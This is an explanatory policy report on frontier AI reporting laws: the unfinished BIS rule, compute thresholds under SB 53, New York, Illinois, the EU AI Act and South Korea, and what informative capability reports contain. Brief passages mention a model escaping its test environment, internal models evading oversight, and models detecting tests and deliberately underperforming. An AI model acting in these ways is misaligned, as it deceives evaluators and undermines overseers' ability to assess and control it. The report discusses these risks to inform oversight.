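The second trigger was acquiring, developing or coming into possession of a large computing cluster. BIS kept the order's threshold of 10^20 operations per second, equivalent to roughly 50,000 to 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips, depending on numerical precision. It raised the minimum connection speed to 300 gigabits per second, which would have excluded some slower clusters. It also dropped the condition that all the machines be in one data centre, so a company could not have avoided reporting by spreading a cluster across several buildings.

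### The quarterly cycle

Under the proposed rule, anyone who met either trigger, or planned to within six months, would have to email BIS by the next quarterly date (15 January, 15 April, 15 July or 15 October). BIS would then send detailed questions, and the company would have 30 calendar days to answer them. If BIS found the answers incomplete, the company would have 14 days to resubmit them, and another 14 days each time they were still incomplete. If the answers were complete but unclear, it would have seven days to clarify them and could ask for more time.

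Under the proposed rule, a developer that decided in March to start a large training run in August would have had to notify BIS by 15 April. If BIS had sent its questions on 1 May, the answers would have been due on 31 May, more than two months before training began. Officials could therefore have asked about the security of the model's weights before training produced them.

The timetable would have worked less well for decisions made at short notice. A developer that decided on 16 April to start training in May would not have had to notify BIS until 15 July, and its answers to BIS's questions might not have arrived until the second half of August. The rule set no deadline for BIS to send those questions, so a slow or understaffed office could have lengthened the delay.

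Under the proposed rule, a company that stopped all reportable activity would still have had to confirm this in each of the next seven quarters. After that, it would not have had to file again until it had something new to report.

### What BIS could ask

The questions had to cover training activities, model weights and red-team results, the three subjects in the executive order. Under a fourth heading, BIS could ask for any other information about safety and reliability, or about activities and risks that raised national security concerns. Because BIS did not publish the questions, officials could have asked about a new danger without amending the regulation, but companies could not know in advance what records to keep. CCIA wanted BIS to develop a standard questionnaire through open consultation and to consult again before changing it.

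The proposed rule would have required developers to report test results but not to run any tests. If a company had tested very little, BIS could at least have noticed how little it reported and asked why.

BIS also left out incident reports, a serious omission in a scheme meant to warn the government about dangerous models. If a model had broken out of its test environment in February, its developer would not have had to tell BIS that month. BIS might have learned of it by asking the right question after the April notification.

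All the answers would have been confidential, because the Defense Production Act, which BIS relied on, forbids officials to publish such information unless the president decides that withholding it would harm national defence. The Act also makes it a crime to wilfully refuse to provide the information, punishable by a fine of up to $10,000, up to a year in prison, or both. The fine is trivial for a frontier developer, but its executives would probably have taken the threat of prison seriously.

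### The cost, and what the public said

BIS estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds, all of them well-resourced technology companies. It estimated that compliance would take a total of 5,000 hours a year, or about two and a half full-time jobs. Split among 15 companies, that is 333 hours each, or roughly two weeks of one person's time every quarter.

Industry groups thought the estimate was too low. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024), the country's largest business lobby, reached that conclusion after asking its members. A company would have to bring together the teams that run its data centres, build and test its models, forecast customers' demand for computing power, and give legal advice. BIS's estimate implies an average of at least 333 hours per company, because the average rises if fewer companies report, but the Chamber treated 333 hours as the most that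 BIS expected any company to spend. Even so, the Chamber was probably right that the work would take longer. A proper account of a frontier model's red-team tests could easily take several specialists more than two weeks.

The Chamber wanted reports once a year. CCIA would have accepted reports every six months, with 60 days to answer questions instead of 30. Neither group asked BIS to abandon the rule, and CCIA said it supported the effort to make these models safe and reliable. But annual reporting would have removed much of the rule's value, because a company could train a model, release it and replace it with a better one between two reports. Shortening the questionnaire would have been a better way to save work than making reports less frequent.

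Some of the industry's complaints were about drafting, and BIS could have fixed them easily. Both groups asked whether a company had to keep describing a cluster that it had already reported. BIS had written in its introduction to the rule that a company with no changes could just notify it of that, but the draft regulation allowed this only if the company had no reportable activities. Both groups also wanted an explicit exemption from the Freedom of Information Act, under which the public can request government records. CCIA objected to the use of email for such sensitive information. The draft required email only for the notifications and left open how companies would send their detailed answers, but even a notification could reveal a company's plan to train a large model within six months, which is a valuable secret.

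Other groups wanted BIS to go further. In *Request for Comment on BIS Rule*, a submission for the Future of Life Institute, Chaudhry (2024) proposed fuller quarterly reports on red-team results and safety practices, a confidential channel for workers at AI companies, and a registry of large collections of chips. *Response to BIS RFC on Establishment of Reporting Requirements*, from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), also recommended a voluntary route for individual employees and outsiders to report. A worker's account could have exposed a misleading answer from an employer, which the draft rule otherwise gave BIS no way to do except by asking the same company more questions.

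In *Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security's Proposed Rule*, written for the Center for Data Innovation, Omaar (2024) asked BIS to adjust the requirements so that they did not put open-source developers at a disadvantage. Questions about who possesses a model's weights make little sense once anyone can download them, but they are still useful before release, when the developer can decide to keep the weights private.

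### Was the Defense Production Act the right law?

Congress passed the Defense Production Act in 1950, during the Korean War, to let the president direct industry for national defence. Section 705 allows the president to obtain information "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise" to enforce or administer the Act, including for studies of whether American industry can support national defence. BIS uses this power to survey industries that matter to the military. It had last surveyed the AI industry in 1994, according to Bullock and colleagues.

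BIS therefore had to connect tests of commercial AI models to defence, and it gave several reasons in the Federal Register (2024). Makers of aircraft, satellites and security software were building AI into their products, so the government needed to know which companies could supply suitable models. The armed forces could not depend on a model that behaved unpredictably or that an enemy could disable, so officials needed information about models' safety and security. The government also had to prepare for enemies who might use the same models to develop weapons.

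Republican officials, libertarian commentators and some technology lobbyists questioned this use of the Act. In *Executive Orders on AI*, a brief for the free-market Mercatus Center, Mehra (2025) accepted that the wording of section 705 is broad, but argued that the president may use it only to carry out the Act's purpose of securing the supply of goods and services critical to national defence. Past presidents had used the Act for minerals, ventilators and vaccines. AI was not in short supply, and she thought the information would mainly help officials write future regulations. She also thought a court might apply the major questions doctrine, under which judges hesitate to read a power of great economic or political significance into a law unless Congress clearly granted it.

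Bullock and colleagues at the Institute for Law & AI, a legal think tank, had already answered some of these points. They noted that Section 705 does not require a national emergency. They also rejected the claim that the Act is about promoting production and so cannot support safety rules. They argued that testing is part of making any sophisticated product, and pointed out that BIS had used the same power in 2018 to examine security spending in the supply chain of the C-17 military aircraft.

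Their reading is more convincing on the question of purpose. Mehra took her examples of vague social aims, such as labelling AI content and preventing discrimination, from the opening sections of the executive order, but Section 4.2 refers to national defence and the protection of critical infrastructure. Congress has included critical infrastructure in the Act's definition of national defence. The major questions argument also looks weak for a duty that covered at most 15 companies. Even if the work had been ten times what BIS estimated, it would have occupied about 25 people.

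The critics had a stronger case about how long the duty would last. Bullock and colleagues acknowledged that earlier surveys had captured an industry at one moment, whereas this one would continue indefinitely. When Congress renewed the Act in 1992, President George H. W. Bush objected that using section 705 to collect industrial data in peacetime would intrude on American businesses. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) even planned to run the scheme under its existing paperwork approval for industrial surveys. BIS also weakened its case in its press release by describing the information as vital for ensuring that the technology met "stringent standards for safety and reliability". That sounds more like a safety regulator's aim than a survey office's, and the rule contained no such standards.

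The two sides disagreed less than it first appears. Mehra thought courts would probably uphold an order requiring AI companies to disclose security vulnerabilities as a defense against foreign adversaries. Such an order would have covered much of what BIS wanted to ask. No court decided the question, because nobody had sued by July 2024 and the executive order did not last long enough for a final rule to be challenged.

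The Act was also an insecure legal basis for the rule because its main powers were due to expire in September 2025 unless Congress renewed them. The Center for AI Policy, a Washington advocacy group, supported the rule in its *Comment on BIS Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced AI Models* (2024) and urged Congress to authorise it explicitly. A specific statute would have protected the reporting duty from a lawsuit and from a new president. The National Taxpayers Union, in *Recent Defense Production Act Use on AI & Drug Manufacturing*, wanted Congress to consider limiting the president's powers under the Act before renewing them. Broad readings of the Act continued after Biden left office. Grantham-Philips's *What to know about Defense Protection Act and the Pentagon’s Anthropic ultimatum* reports that Trump administration officials later threatened to invoke it to gain wider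 military use of Anthropic's models.

### How it ended

Comments closed on 11 October 2024, a little over three months before the change of president, and BIS did not finish the rule in that time. Donald Trump had promised to repeal Biden's order, and he did so through Executive Order 14148 on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, as the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* records. His own 2026 order on advanced models relied on voluntary cooperation.

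BIS could still legally have finished the rule after the revocation, because Section 705 remained in force. But three days later Trump ordered officials to review everything the government had done under Biden's order, and to suspend, revise or rescind whatever conflicted with his policy of removing barriers to AI development. BIS issued no final rule, and in early 2026 a tracker of federal regulations still listed the rule as a proposal with its comment period closed.

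No quarterly report under the rule ever fell due, so no company filed one. Some companies did answer the January 2024 survey. In September 2024, BIS wrote that it had collected the information the executive order called for, and that these companies would need to report only what had changed. It did not publish how many companies replied, which ones they were or what they disclosed. Raimondo had described a continuing duty, so companies may have sent updates later in 2024, but the department never confirmed this publicly. BIS believed its threshold was still higher than the computing power used to train all or virtually all models in use, so the answers it received were probably more about companies' plans than about finished frontier models.

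## Which developers must report

BIS expected its rule to apply to at most 15 companies, and later laws target a similarly small group. Each sets a test, usually of training compute, rather than naming companies, and developers must work out whether they meet it. Small differences between these tests can determine whether a company has to report.

### Estimating training compute

A developer can estimate a model's training compute before training begins, because it depends mainly on two numbers that the developer chooses in advance. They are the number of parameters (the numerical weights that training adjusts) and the number of tokens (words or parts of words) in the training data. The usual approximation is:

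training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

For each token, the model does about one multiplication and one addition per parameter. Calculating how to adjust the parameters takes about four more operations per parameter.

Training a model with 400 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens therefore takes 6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 3.6 × 10^25 operations, which is above the EU's threshold of 10^25 and below California's 10^26. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, released in 2024, was about this size. Many large models use only some of their parameters to process each token, and only these active parameters count in the formula. Training a model with 2 trillion active parameters on 20 trillion tokens takes 2.4 × 10^26 operations, which exceeds both thresholds.

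The formula describes the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. Developers then usually apply reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training reinforces the successful ones. Each token of an attempt takes about two operations per parameter to generate and six more to train on. The 400-billion-parameter model would reach 10^26 operations after reinforcement learning on about 20 trillion tokens of its own attempts. According to the text published by AGORA, SB 53 counts this computation, along with fine-tuning and other material changes. A model can therefore become a frontier model months after its release.

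South Korea's draft guidelines of September 2025 let companies measure compute with a theoretical formula, a statistical estimate or logs from their hardware, according to Baker Botts' *South Korean Ministry of Science and ICT Issues Package of Regulations*. The logs should be the most accurate, but outsiders do not have them.

### The tests in five laws

New York and Illinois now use the same two tests as California. A frontier developer is one that trains a model with more than 10^26 operations, and a large frontier developer also has revenue above $500 million. That figure covers the previous calendar year and includes affiliates, so Google DeepMind counts as large because of Alphabet's revenue. Smaller frontier developers must still report incidents, but they do not have to send the states summaries of the risks from using their models internally.

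The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee added the revenue test to SB 53 to avoid overburdening small start-ups, and first set it at $100 million. A later analysis by the committee lists the increase to $500 million among several concessions to the bill's opponents. Another concession removed the Attorney General's power to adjust by regulation which developers the law covers. Instead, the state's Department of Technology must recommend any changes to the legislature each year, starting by 1 January 2027. It must consider whether a company can tell in advance that the law will apply to it, how simple the test is, and whether outsiders can check the result. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on putting SB 53 into practice, lists the choice of companies among the early decisions that will shape the law for years.

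New York at first defined large developers by their spending. Under an earlier version of the RAISE Act, published by the New York State Senate, a company qualified if it had trained at least one frontier model at a computing cost above $5 million and had spent more than $100 million in total on computing power to train such models. When Governor Kathy Hochul signed the Act in December 2025, she objected that it would impose broad obligations "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The amendments she signed on 27 March 2026 adopted California's tests. This narrowed the group of large developers, according to *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, a summary by the law firm Morrison Foerster. The new tests exclude start-ups that spend heavily on training but have few sales, which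 the old test would have covered.

The amended Act, set out in the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), also requires large developers to register with a new office in the Department of Financial Services. They must file a statement of their identity and ownership, renew it at least every two years, and pay a share of the office's costs. The office will publish a list of developers that have filed. The Act exempts accredited universities in the state when they do academic research. It also defines a "person" as a private individual or non-governmental body, so it would not cover a model that a national laboratory trained for itself.

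Illinois became the third state with such a law when Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, the same day as New York's. The version in the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires large developers to register every year with the state's emergency management agency, which will also publish a list. In both Illinois and New York, a large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model without a current filing. Neither text gives officials grounds for refusing a filing, though the requirement otherwise resembles a licence.

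The EU's test is the most flexible, and it does not depend on revenue. Under Article 51 of the AI Act, a general-purpose model has "systemic risk" if its capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The law presumes this of any model trained with more than 10^25 operations, unless the developer obtains an exemption, which *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026), a guide for laboratory staff, calls a waiver from the AI Office. When the Commission decides whether to designate a model below the threshold, it considers factors such as the model's size, its results on capability tests and its number of users. Under an annex to the Act, a model is presumed to have a high impact on the European market once at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to it.

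South Korea's test is the narrowest. According to Chambers' *Korea Releases Draft Enforcement Decree of the AI Framework Act*, the draft decree required a model both to reach 10^26 operations and to match criteria that the science minister would publish, based on the state of the technology and the degree of risk. Baker Botts described the same drafts in one passage as covering models that met either condition, but the government's statements suggest that a model must meet both. The duty was in force in January 2026, but officials believed that no existing model, Korean or foreign, met the criteria, as Jie (2026) reported in *South Korea sets AI safety rules, first in world*, so in their view it applied to nobody.

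| Law | Training compute | Other tests | How the test can change |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | More than 10^26 operations | Revenue above $500 million for stricter duties | New legislation, with yearly advice from the Department of Technology |
| New York RAISE Act | More than 10^26 | Same revenue test; large developers must register | New legislation; the new office can recommend changes |
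| Illinois SB 315 | More than 10^26 | Same revenue test; large developers must register | New legislation; the agency can recommend changes |
| EU AI Act | More than 10^25, as a presumption | Developers can rebut it; the Commission can designate other models | The Commission can amend the threshold |
| South Korea AI Basic Act | At least 10^26 | The minister's criteria on technology and risk | Government decree and ministerial notice |

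### How many developers this covers

Nobody outside the companies knows exactly how many models pass each threshold. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of these laws by the Washington think tank CSIS, gives estimates from the research group Epoch AI. As of May 2026, Epoch tracked three models above 10^26 operations (xAI's Grok 3 and Grok 4, and OpenAI's GPT-4.5) and about 15 more between 10^25 and 10^26. On these figures, the EU's presumption covered about 18 models, and the American states' test covered three, from two companies.

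Three is almost certainly too low. Epoch has to estimate compute from what companies disclose, and the leading developers disclose little about their newest models. Anthropic has no model among the three, yet it published a compliance framework for SB 53 before the law took effect. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* estimates the law covers five to eight companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft. That range is plausible, but Brookings also says no current model meets the compute threshold, which conflicts with Epoch's estimates.

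Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* cites projections that about 30 models will have been trained with more than 10^26 operations by 2027, and more than 200 by 2030. Most of those 200 will probably be much less capable than the best models available then.

The registers in New York and Illinois should replace some of this guesswork. New York had begun registering companies by mid-November, according to *프런티어 AI, 규제 틀 안으로…안전관리 의무화 확산* by the Korean journalist 김 (2026). The registers will not include frontier developers with revenue below $500 million, the ones officials are least likely to have heard of.

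### Where compute fails as a test

Training compute is a reasonable first filter, because developers can estimate it in advance and models trained with more of it have generally been more capable. But compute is only a rough guide to how dangerous a model is, and it is becoming less reliable.

A model's abilities also depend on how much computation it uses after training. Many current models work through a problem at length before they answer, and a customer can run many copies at once. If a model generates 100 times as many tokens on a hard problem, it uses about 100 times as much computation and may solve problems it would otherwise fail. None of this computation counts towards any of the thresholds. A developer could improve a model's performance at cyberattacks by giving it more time and better tools, without bringing it closer to the 10^26 threshold.

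Distillation, in which a developer trains a small model on the output of a stronger one, is another problem. Suppose a company uses the 2-trillion-parameter model above to generate 5 trillion tokens, then trains a 30-billion-parameter model on them. Training the small model takes 9 × 10^23 operations, less than a hundredth of California's threshold, although the model acquires some of the larger one's abilities. Generating the tokens takes another 2 × 10^25 operations, which the American statutes do not mention. The Commission's guidelines of July 2025 count computation used to make synthetic training data, so the small model could exceed the EU's threshold.

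An earlier version of New York's RAISE Act covered distilled models that cost at least $5 million in computing power, but the final version dropped that clause. CSIS thought the clause could have missed small, dangerous models made with other techniques. That objection is fair, but without the clause, the law covers distilled models only if their own training exceeds 10^26 operations.

Fine-tuning is harder to handle because the person who changes the model is often not the company that trained it. Anyone can download an open-weight model (one whose weights have been published) and train it further. Fine-tuning the 400-billion-parameter model on 10 million tokens takes 2.4 × 10^19 operations, less than a millionth of the original training compute. Even a small amount of fine-tuning can remove a model's safeguards. SB 53 defines a frontier developer by the computing power that person has used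 or intends to use, so someone who fine-tunes another company's model would normally have no duty. The Commission's guidelines generally treat the modifier as a new provider only if the change takes more than a third of the original training compute. For this model, a third is 1.2 × 10^25 operations, which few outsiders could afford.

Requiring reports from everyone who fine-tunes a model would make little sense, because thousands of companies and hobbyists do it, almost always harmlessly. The original developer is better placed to report, before publishing the weights, how easily others could remove the model's safeguards.

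Cheaper training may be the most serious problem, because it affects every model. DeepSeek built R1, which nearly matched the best American models in January 2025, on its earlier model DeepSeek-V3. V3 has 37 billion active parameters and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, so the formula gives 3.3 × 10^24 operations, about a third of the EU's threshold and a thirtieth of California's. As methods improve, developers can build equally dangerous models with less computation, while cheaper chips let more companies exceed the threshold with ordinary models.

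Specialised models can also fall below the threshold. Evo 2, a DNA model released in 2025, has 40 billion parameters and was trained on about 9.3 trillion units of genetic code, which works out at about 2.2 × 10^24 operations. It would have exceeded the separate, lower threshold for biological models in Biden's executive order, but the three state laws have no such threshold. California's legislators recognised part of the problem in the findings of SB 53, where they accepted that models from smaller companies, or from behind the frontier, may one day pose a catastrophic risk, and that the state may then need another law.

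### Alternatives to a compute threshold

The most direct alternative is to cover models according to what they can do. The EU Act does this in principle, since compute only creates a presumption about capabilities. ITIF, an American technology think tank, criticised South Korea's compute threshold as blunt in *One Law Sets South Korea's AI Policy* (2025) and preferred oversight based on performance. According to Crowell & Moring, President Trump's June 2026 order on frontier models sets no compute threshold and leaves the definition to the director of the National Security Agency.

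A capability test would cover an efficient model like DeepSeek's and exclude a large but unremarkable one. However, someone has to test the model before anyone knows whether the duty applies, so a developer could avoid having to report a dangerous ability by testing carelessly and missing it. Results also vary with the tools and time that testers give a model. A company cannot apply the test before training, and outsiders cannot easily check the result. California's Department of Technology has to consider both points. A capability test works better as a way for officials to add models that a compute threshold has missed.

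Some legislators have proposed thresholds based on spending. Under a Michigan bill that CSIS describes, a developer would have to report on a model that cost more than $5 million in computing power if the developer had also spent more than $100 million on such models in the past year. A separate bill in the Illinois General Assembly would treat a model as a frontier model if it passed 10^26 operations or cost more than $100 million in computing power. A spending threshold has the advantage of rising with the frontier, because $100 million buys more computation as prices fall, whereas a fixed number of operations covers more and more ordinary models. But cost depends on accounting, so a company that owns its chips, rents them at a discount or receives them from an investor could report very different figures for the same training.

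In a 2025 paper for the Carnegie Endowment, Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan argued for regulating the company instead of the model. They wrote that the risks come from a developer's activities as a whole, including its security, research methods and internal use of models, and suggested annual spending on AI research and development as a possible trigger. That July, Anthropic proposed a similar approach, a transparency law that would apply to the largest developers. Its possible cut-offs were annual revenue of around $100 million or research and capital spending of around $1 billion.

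A test based on the company would suit internal-use reports particularly well, because the company would stay covered whichever model it was using. A company also could not easily evade the test by dividing training into several runs. But a large company might spend a billion dollars on AI for cars or advertising without building anything dangerous, and would have to explain that it had nothing to report. A small company with an unusually efficient method would still not be covered.

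The three states have adopted only half of this idea, since they test companies by revenue. Safe Superintelligence, an American start-up, had raised about $3 billion by 2025 and planned to sell nothing until it had built a superintelligent system. If it trained a frontier model, it would have to report critical safety incidents. But without revenue, it would not have to send summaries of the risks from internal use, even though all of its use would be internal. Legislators could close this gap by adding research spending as an alternative to revenue.

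Of the existing tests, the EU's deals with the most of these problems, because officials can add models it misses and exempt models it wrongly covers. But they must first learn that an unusual model exists, and a developer below the threshold has no duty to tell them. The threshold of 10^25 also covers some models that are no longer near the frontier. Raising it would save their developers work, and the Commission could still designate individual models below the new threshold.

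### Foreign developers and open weights

All five laws can apply to foreign companies. Crowell & Moring read the state laws as covering any developer whose models are accessible to users in California, New York or Illinois, which includes practically every major developer in the world. New York's Act applies to models "developed, deployed, or operating in whole or in part" in the state. The EU Act covers any company that puts a model on the EU market, wherever it is based. A developer outside the EU must generally appoint a representative there. A company that keeps a model off the EU market has no such duty.

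South Korea's law covers foreign companies whose systems may affect Korean users. According to Eichen's *A window into South Korea's AI Basic Act*, those with no address in the country must appoint a local representative if they have total annual revenue above 1 trillion won (about $680 million), revenue from AI services above 10 billion won (about $7 million), or at least a million daily users in Korea. Meeting one of these thresholds does not by itself make a company subject to the frontier safety duties.

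Reporting rules are harder to enforce against developers without staff or property in the United States. A state can sue OpenAI or Google, which have both. A Chinese developer with neither could ignore a demand from New York, where the penalty for failing to register is $1,000 a day, though it would have more reason to comply if it wanted to sell services to American businesses.

Publishing a model's weights does not exempt its developer. SB 53 counts making a model available for copying or modification as deployment, and the EU's exemptions for open-source models do not cover those with systemic risk. But a foreign developer can publish weights online without opening an office or signing a contract in any other country. An American cloud company may then run the model for paying customers. The state laws do not require that company to report problems, even if it sees them first, because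 it did not train the model. Under the Commission's guidelines, however, if the original developer has clearly excluded the EU market, a company that builds the model into a product and sells it there takes on the provider's duties.

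## Reports on a model's capabilities and safeguards

A company that meets one of these tests must file different documents at different points in a model's life. Suppose, for example, that a large American developer that has signed the EU's Code of Practice plans to train the 2-trillion-parameter model described above, using 2.4 × 10^26 operations. It reserves the computing power on 1 February 2027 and trains the model from March to the end of May. Employees start using it on 1 June, and the company releases it in Europe and the United States on 1 September.

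| Date | Event | European Union | California |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 February 2027 | The company reserves computing power | Notice to the Commission by 15 February | No filing |
| 1 March to 31 May | Training | Safety framework final by 15 March and with the AI Office by 22 March | No filing, but the company's framework must already be on its website |
| 1 June | Employees start using the model | No filing | The next quarterly summary to Cal OES covers any assessment of the risks |
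| 1 September | Release | Model Report to the AI Office | Transparency report on the company's website |
| 1 March 2028 | Six months after release | Updated Model Report | Quarterly summaries continue |

### Before and during training

The two-week notification period in Article 52 of the AI Act can start before training does because, according to the Act's preamble (Mishcon de Reya, *Recital 112*), training takes considerable planning and developers allocate the computing power in advance. On that reading, the company in the example must notify the Commission by 15 February, two weeks before training begins.

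The company would gain very little time by arguing that plans change and that it can't be certain until training begins. A training run of 2.4 × 10^26 operations passes the EU's threshold of 10^25 after about 4% of the work, on the fourth day of a three-month run, so the notice would still be due by 18 March.

The notice has to show that the model meets the legal test, so it is mainly an estimate of training compute and does not describe the model's capabilities, which nobody knows yet. Article 52, as published by the European Commission, also requires the Commission to publish an up-to-date list of models with systemic risk while protecting trade secrets. The article sets no deadline for adding a model to the list.

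The next document is the safety framework, which describes how the company assesses and reduces risks across all its models. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) requires the company to approve the framework within four weeks of the notice and at least two weeks before the model goes on sale. The company must then send the AI Office an unredacted copy within five business days of approval. An established developer will usually have a framework already and only need to keep it current.

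The framework divides each major risk into measurable tiers, including at least one that the model has not reached. It describes the safeguards that each tier calls for, and whether governments or other outsiders have any say in the decision to go ahead. The company must also estimate when it will have a model that exceeds the highest tier its models have reached so far. It can give a range of dates or a probability distribution, with its reasons. This forecast may be the most useful part of the framework, because it gives officials time to prepare for dangers that do not exist yet, such as a model that the company expects to reach a higher biological risk tier within a year.

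During training, the company runs quick tests at points it chose in advance, such as after a certain amount of computation. It does not have to send anyone the results at this stage.

California doesn't require developers to give notice of a training run. It requires large developers to write and publish a framework describing how they set thresholds for dangerous capabilities, protect unreleased weights, use outside evaluators, and deal with the risk that a model used internally will evade oversight. Kodama and Chen explain that the framework's commitments are legally binding. A company can change them, but it must publish any material change within 30 days and justify it.

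### The EU Model Report

The Model Report is the most detailed document that any of these laws requires about a single model. Under the Code, it contains:

- a description of the model's design, training method, training data, abilities and different versions, and of how the company has used it, including to build, supervise or test other models
- a specification of how the company intends the model to behave, including the topics on which it should refuse instructions and the system prompt (the standing instructions it receives before a user types anything)
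- the company's reasons for considering the risks acceptable, the safety margin it allowed, and an account of how it made the decision
- estimates of each risk, and all the test results that help to explain it, with details of how the company ran and scored the tests and how the scores compare with those of humans
- the safeguards against misuse and theft, and the limitations of the safeguards against misuse
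- the company's plans for developing the model over the next six months, and how later models may differ
- any available reports by outside evaluators and security reviewers, or an explanation of why no outsider evaluated the model
- anything about the model that changes the wider risks, such as a cheaper way to train or written reasoning that people find harder to follow.

Any public summary needs only a high-level description of the risk assessment and the safeguards, and it can leave out commercially sensitive information and anything that would weaken the safeguards. A company may publish far more, as Anthropic did for Claude Mythos Preview. But the AI Office is entitled to some material that companies rarely publish, such as randomly chosen test transcripts, development plans for the next six months, and an unedited account of where the safeguards fail.

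If the company uses the 15 extra business days the Code allows, the AI Office may not have the full report until 22 September. Until then it has an interim version with the company's reasons for release and any changes to the wider risks. The interim version does not have to include the test results, so officials could have the company's reasons for three weeks before they see the evidence for them.

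The company must update the report if its reasons for releasing the model no longer hold, for example because the model has gained new tools or researchers have developed a better test. If the company caused the change, it must finish updating the report before customers get the new version. The company can skip the six-monthly update if the model has not changed or if a more capable model will replace it within a month.

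The largest gap in the EU timetable is between 1 June and 1 September. During that time the company is using the model internally, perhaps for its own research, while the AI Office has only a compute estimate and a general framework. The Commission can request more information, but it has to know what to ask for. If the company never puts the model on the EU market, no Model Report is due.

### Internal use and release under the state laws

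California partly fills this gap. The company in the example already sends Cal OES a summary every three months. Its summary for the second quarter of 2027 would include any assessment it had made of catastrophic risks from using the new model internally. Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)* directs companies to submit these summaries through a secure portal, which also accepts reports of critical safety incidents.

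The words "any assessment" leave the company much freedom. SB 53 does not list what an assessment must cover, and a company that made none that quarter would have nothing to summarise, although it might then be breaking its own framework. The company can also report less often than quarterly without Cal OES's agreement, as long as the schedule is reasonable and it informs Cal OES in writing.

SB 53 requires a frontier developer to publish a transparency report when it releases a model, and another if it later releases a substantially modified version. Every frontier developer must include facts such as the release date, supported languages, intended uses and restrictions on use. A large developer must also summarize its catastrophic risk assessments, their results, the role of outside evaluators and the other steps it took under its framework. The law does not require the underlying test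 results, so a few paragraphs might be enough to comply.

California receives the same version of this report as the public, so state officials can't see what a company has redacted unless they obtain it in an investigation. The company must describe what kind of material it removed and why, as far as it safely can, and keep the full text for five years. In the EU, the AI Office can see what companies redact from the public version.

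AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes the laws of all three states as built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. Kodama and Chen wrote in January 2026 that New York's Act requires a more detailed framework than California's. From 2027 a large developer will also have to send summaries of internal-use risks to the authorities in New York and Illinois, as well as registering with both. Neither state requires anything as thorough as the Model Report.

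### What makes a capability report informative

A company can fill in every section of a Model Report and still tell officials little about what the model can do. How much they learn depends largely on how the company describes its tests.

A test score means little without the threshold that would have worried the company, which the company should have set before it saw the score. The threshold also needs a link to real harm. For example, a high mark in a multiple-choice biology exam shows that a model knows a lot of biology, but not how much it would help someone in a laboratory. In METR's template for companies that want to follow the Code, the sample wording bases unacceptable levels of risk on test results, an analysis of how an attacker could cause harm, the likely scale and probability of that harm, and a margin for error.

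Officials also need to know how hard the evaluators tried to draw out the ability, a process called elicitation. A model with poor tools, vague instructions or a short time limit may fail at a task that a determined user could get it to do. It may also detect that it is being tested and deliberately do badly, which the Code includes in its definition of deception. A good report therefore states which tools, how much time and how many attempts the model was given, whether its results were still improving when the evaluators stopped, and how they checked that it was not deliberately doing badly.

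Results without safeguards are just as important, because a model that refuses a task may be able to do it once someone gets past its safeguards. The Code calls for a comparison between the risk with safeguards in place and the risk when evaluators have drawn out the model's full abilities.

When a model fails every attempt at a task, it is easy to underestimate the uncertainty in the result. If a model fails all 20 attempts, its true success rate could still be as high as 14%, at the usual 95% level of confidence. If it fails all 300 attempts, the upper limit is about 1%. A company that reports "no successes" without giving the number of attempts leaves out the figure readers most need to interpret the result.

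Outside evaluators have less reason than the company to stop testing early or interpret results generously, but they need enough time and access to test the model well. Kodama and Chen note that the Code recommends at least 20 business days for evaluation before release, and that access may include versions with few safeguards and the model's written reasoning. The company has to report what it gave the evaluators, or arrange for them to tell the AI Office directly. Direct reporting is better because a company may not disclose that its evaluators ran out of time.

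A later template by METR (2025) adds scientific standards. A test should measure what it is meant to measure, its results should apply outside the test, and other people should be able to reproduce them. A test should also include open-ended exploration, because a fixed list of tasks will miss abilities that nobody expected.

Fatima Faisal Khan of the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, raised a more basic objection in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), her commentary on a legislative proposal by OpenAI. According to Khan, experts have no agreed methods for measuring self-improvement, loss of control, or the ability to help with cyberattacks and weapons. This makes it difficult to compare two companies' results, and a law that relied on a single score would be fragile. But it is also a reason to ask companies to describe their tests in more detail. A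 score might be enough if everyone used the same test, but officials need to know how a company ran a test of its own.

### The same test, reported badly and well

Both of these invented extracts describe the same cyber evaluation of the same model. The weak version reads:

> We tested the model's cyber capabilities thoroughly, using leading benchmarks and expert red-teaming. It refused the great majority of harmful requests and stayed below our threshold for severe risk. We are confident that our safeguards are robust.

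The strong version reads:

> Before testing, we set our threshold at the model taking over a simulated company network, without human help, in at least 10% of attempts. A skilled professional needs about 15 hours to take over this network. Nobody was defending it. We switched off the model's safeguards, gave it our best tools and allowed 24 hours per attempt. It succeeded in 3 of 60 attempts (5%, with a 95% confidence interval of 1% to 14%). Our previous model failed all 60. All three successes came in the last six hours, so a longer limit might have produced more. Because the confidence interval includes our threshold, we are treating the model as having reached it. With safeguards on, the model refused 58 of 60 times and failed the other two. An outside firm had 20 working days to defeat the safeguards and succeeded on the ninth day. We have fixed the weakness it found, but the firm has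 not yet retested the model.

An official reading the weak version could conclude that the company ran some tests and was satisfied with the results. The official could not tell whether the model was unable to carry out an attack or only refused to, or what the company would have considered severe. The only sensible response would be to send the company a list of questions.

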